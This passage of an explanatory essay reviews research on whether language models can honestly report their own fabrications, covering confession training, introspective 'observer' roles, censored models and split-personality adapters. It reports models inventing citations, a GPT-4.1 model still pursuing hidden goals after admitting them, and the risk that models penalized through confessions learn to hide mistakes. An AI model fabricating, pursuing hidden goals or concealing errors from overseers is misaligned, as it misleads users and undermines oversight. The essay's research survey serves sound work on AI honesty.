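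One of the five tests covers false claims to have run code and false claims to be human. The honesty-trained model scored about 0.97 on it, but an outside model that only read the conversation scored 0.995. A false claim to have run code is easy to spot when the conversation contains no code run, so a model needs little self-knowledge to score high on this test.

### When the model doesn't know it is fabricating

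A model that doesn't detect its own fabrication would seem to have nothing to confess. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this objection, since almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. Kim and colleagues also found that models had high confidence in their wrong answers on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and almost no confidence on the questions they declined.

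Still, OpenAI's model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, so the objection can't apply to most of them. Some models doubted a software package and then used it anyway, which shows that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate abilities. Asking for a confession gives the model a reason to report doubts it had no reason to mention when answering the original request.

Some of the 93% may also come from a general readiness to confess, since the model confessed after a fifth of its sound responses too. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often models admit to habits that nobody trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to inventing citations in response to 8 of 40 relevant questions, while two Qwen models each did so for 1 of 40. The paper counts these as false confessions, though an ordinary model that says it invents citations may well be right. But Llama also confessed to promoting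 itself and favouring animal welfare at about the same rate, which suggests it agrees too easily.

The main experiment in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* provides better evidence that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3.6 27B to answer questions about itself in a separate role, called an observer. The observer shares the model's weights and internal activity but speaks of the assistant in the third person. It scored 0.907 on the five tests, while two larger models trained on the same data, but without access to Qwen's internal activity, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

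These tests mostly concern what the model did or why, rather than whether it knew a fact. The paper also notes that a model can be sincere and still describe its actions incorrectly. Access to its own activity would help a model report that it had invented a title only if that activity contained some sign of doubt, and such signs are more reliable in some tasks than in others.

How a developer asks for the report can matter as much as the model's ability to detect false responses. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own responses as if another model had written them, the models identified the false ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. When the researchers asked directly whether the last response contained inaccuracies, the larger model raised more false alarms, and the smaller one reported inaccuracies more often after truthful responses than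 after untruthful ones.

When a model writes its self-report may matter too. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) is a case study of a model prompted to include a self-report in its answer. The report mirrored the answer, so a reader would learn little from it beyond what was already in the answer. The model had no special training in writing such reports, so the result doesn't count against trained confessions.

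A self-report can also describe a general tendency without identifying a particular false claim. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), researchers questioned a model that had been fine-tuned on obvious lies, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese. With their method, 420 of 500 reports correctly described the general habit, for example as "I give false information". Such a report would alert a developer to the problem, but a reader couldn't use it to work out which sentences in a biography to doubt.

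### Disclosure or prevention?

An honest report doesn't by itself remove the fabrication from the answer. OpenAI writes of confessions: "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." Likewise, the GPT-4.1 model that Li and colleagues trained to admit its hidden goals still achieved them about as often as before.

A developer could use the reports to decide which answers to show. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, about 44% of the classified responses contained a hallucination. Withholding every response that the model confessed to would leave 45.1% of the total, and about 6% of those would still contain a hallucination. It would also remove 21% of the sound responses, the same kind of loss as training a model to abstain causes.

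Using confessions to penalize the answers would be riskier, because the model could then avoid the penalty by hiding its mistakes. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could lose their effectiveness if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. For the same reason, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

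Even with separate rewards, training the report can change the answer, because both come from the same weights. After observer training, the median length of Qwen's responses to one set of prompts fell from 178 words to 140, although the researchers had also trained the model to keep its original behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Training the adapter therefore can't make the answers worse or more honest.

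Training a model to report honestly can also improve its original answers. The most effective training set for the censored models taught them only to answer follow-up questions honestly, yet their first answers about censored subjects became more truthful. These models had already learned the facts and only had to stop suppressing them. A model that hasn't learned the title of Kalai's dissertation would have to leave it out, and the experiment didn't test whether training in honest reporting teaches a model to do that.
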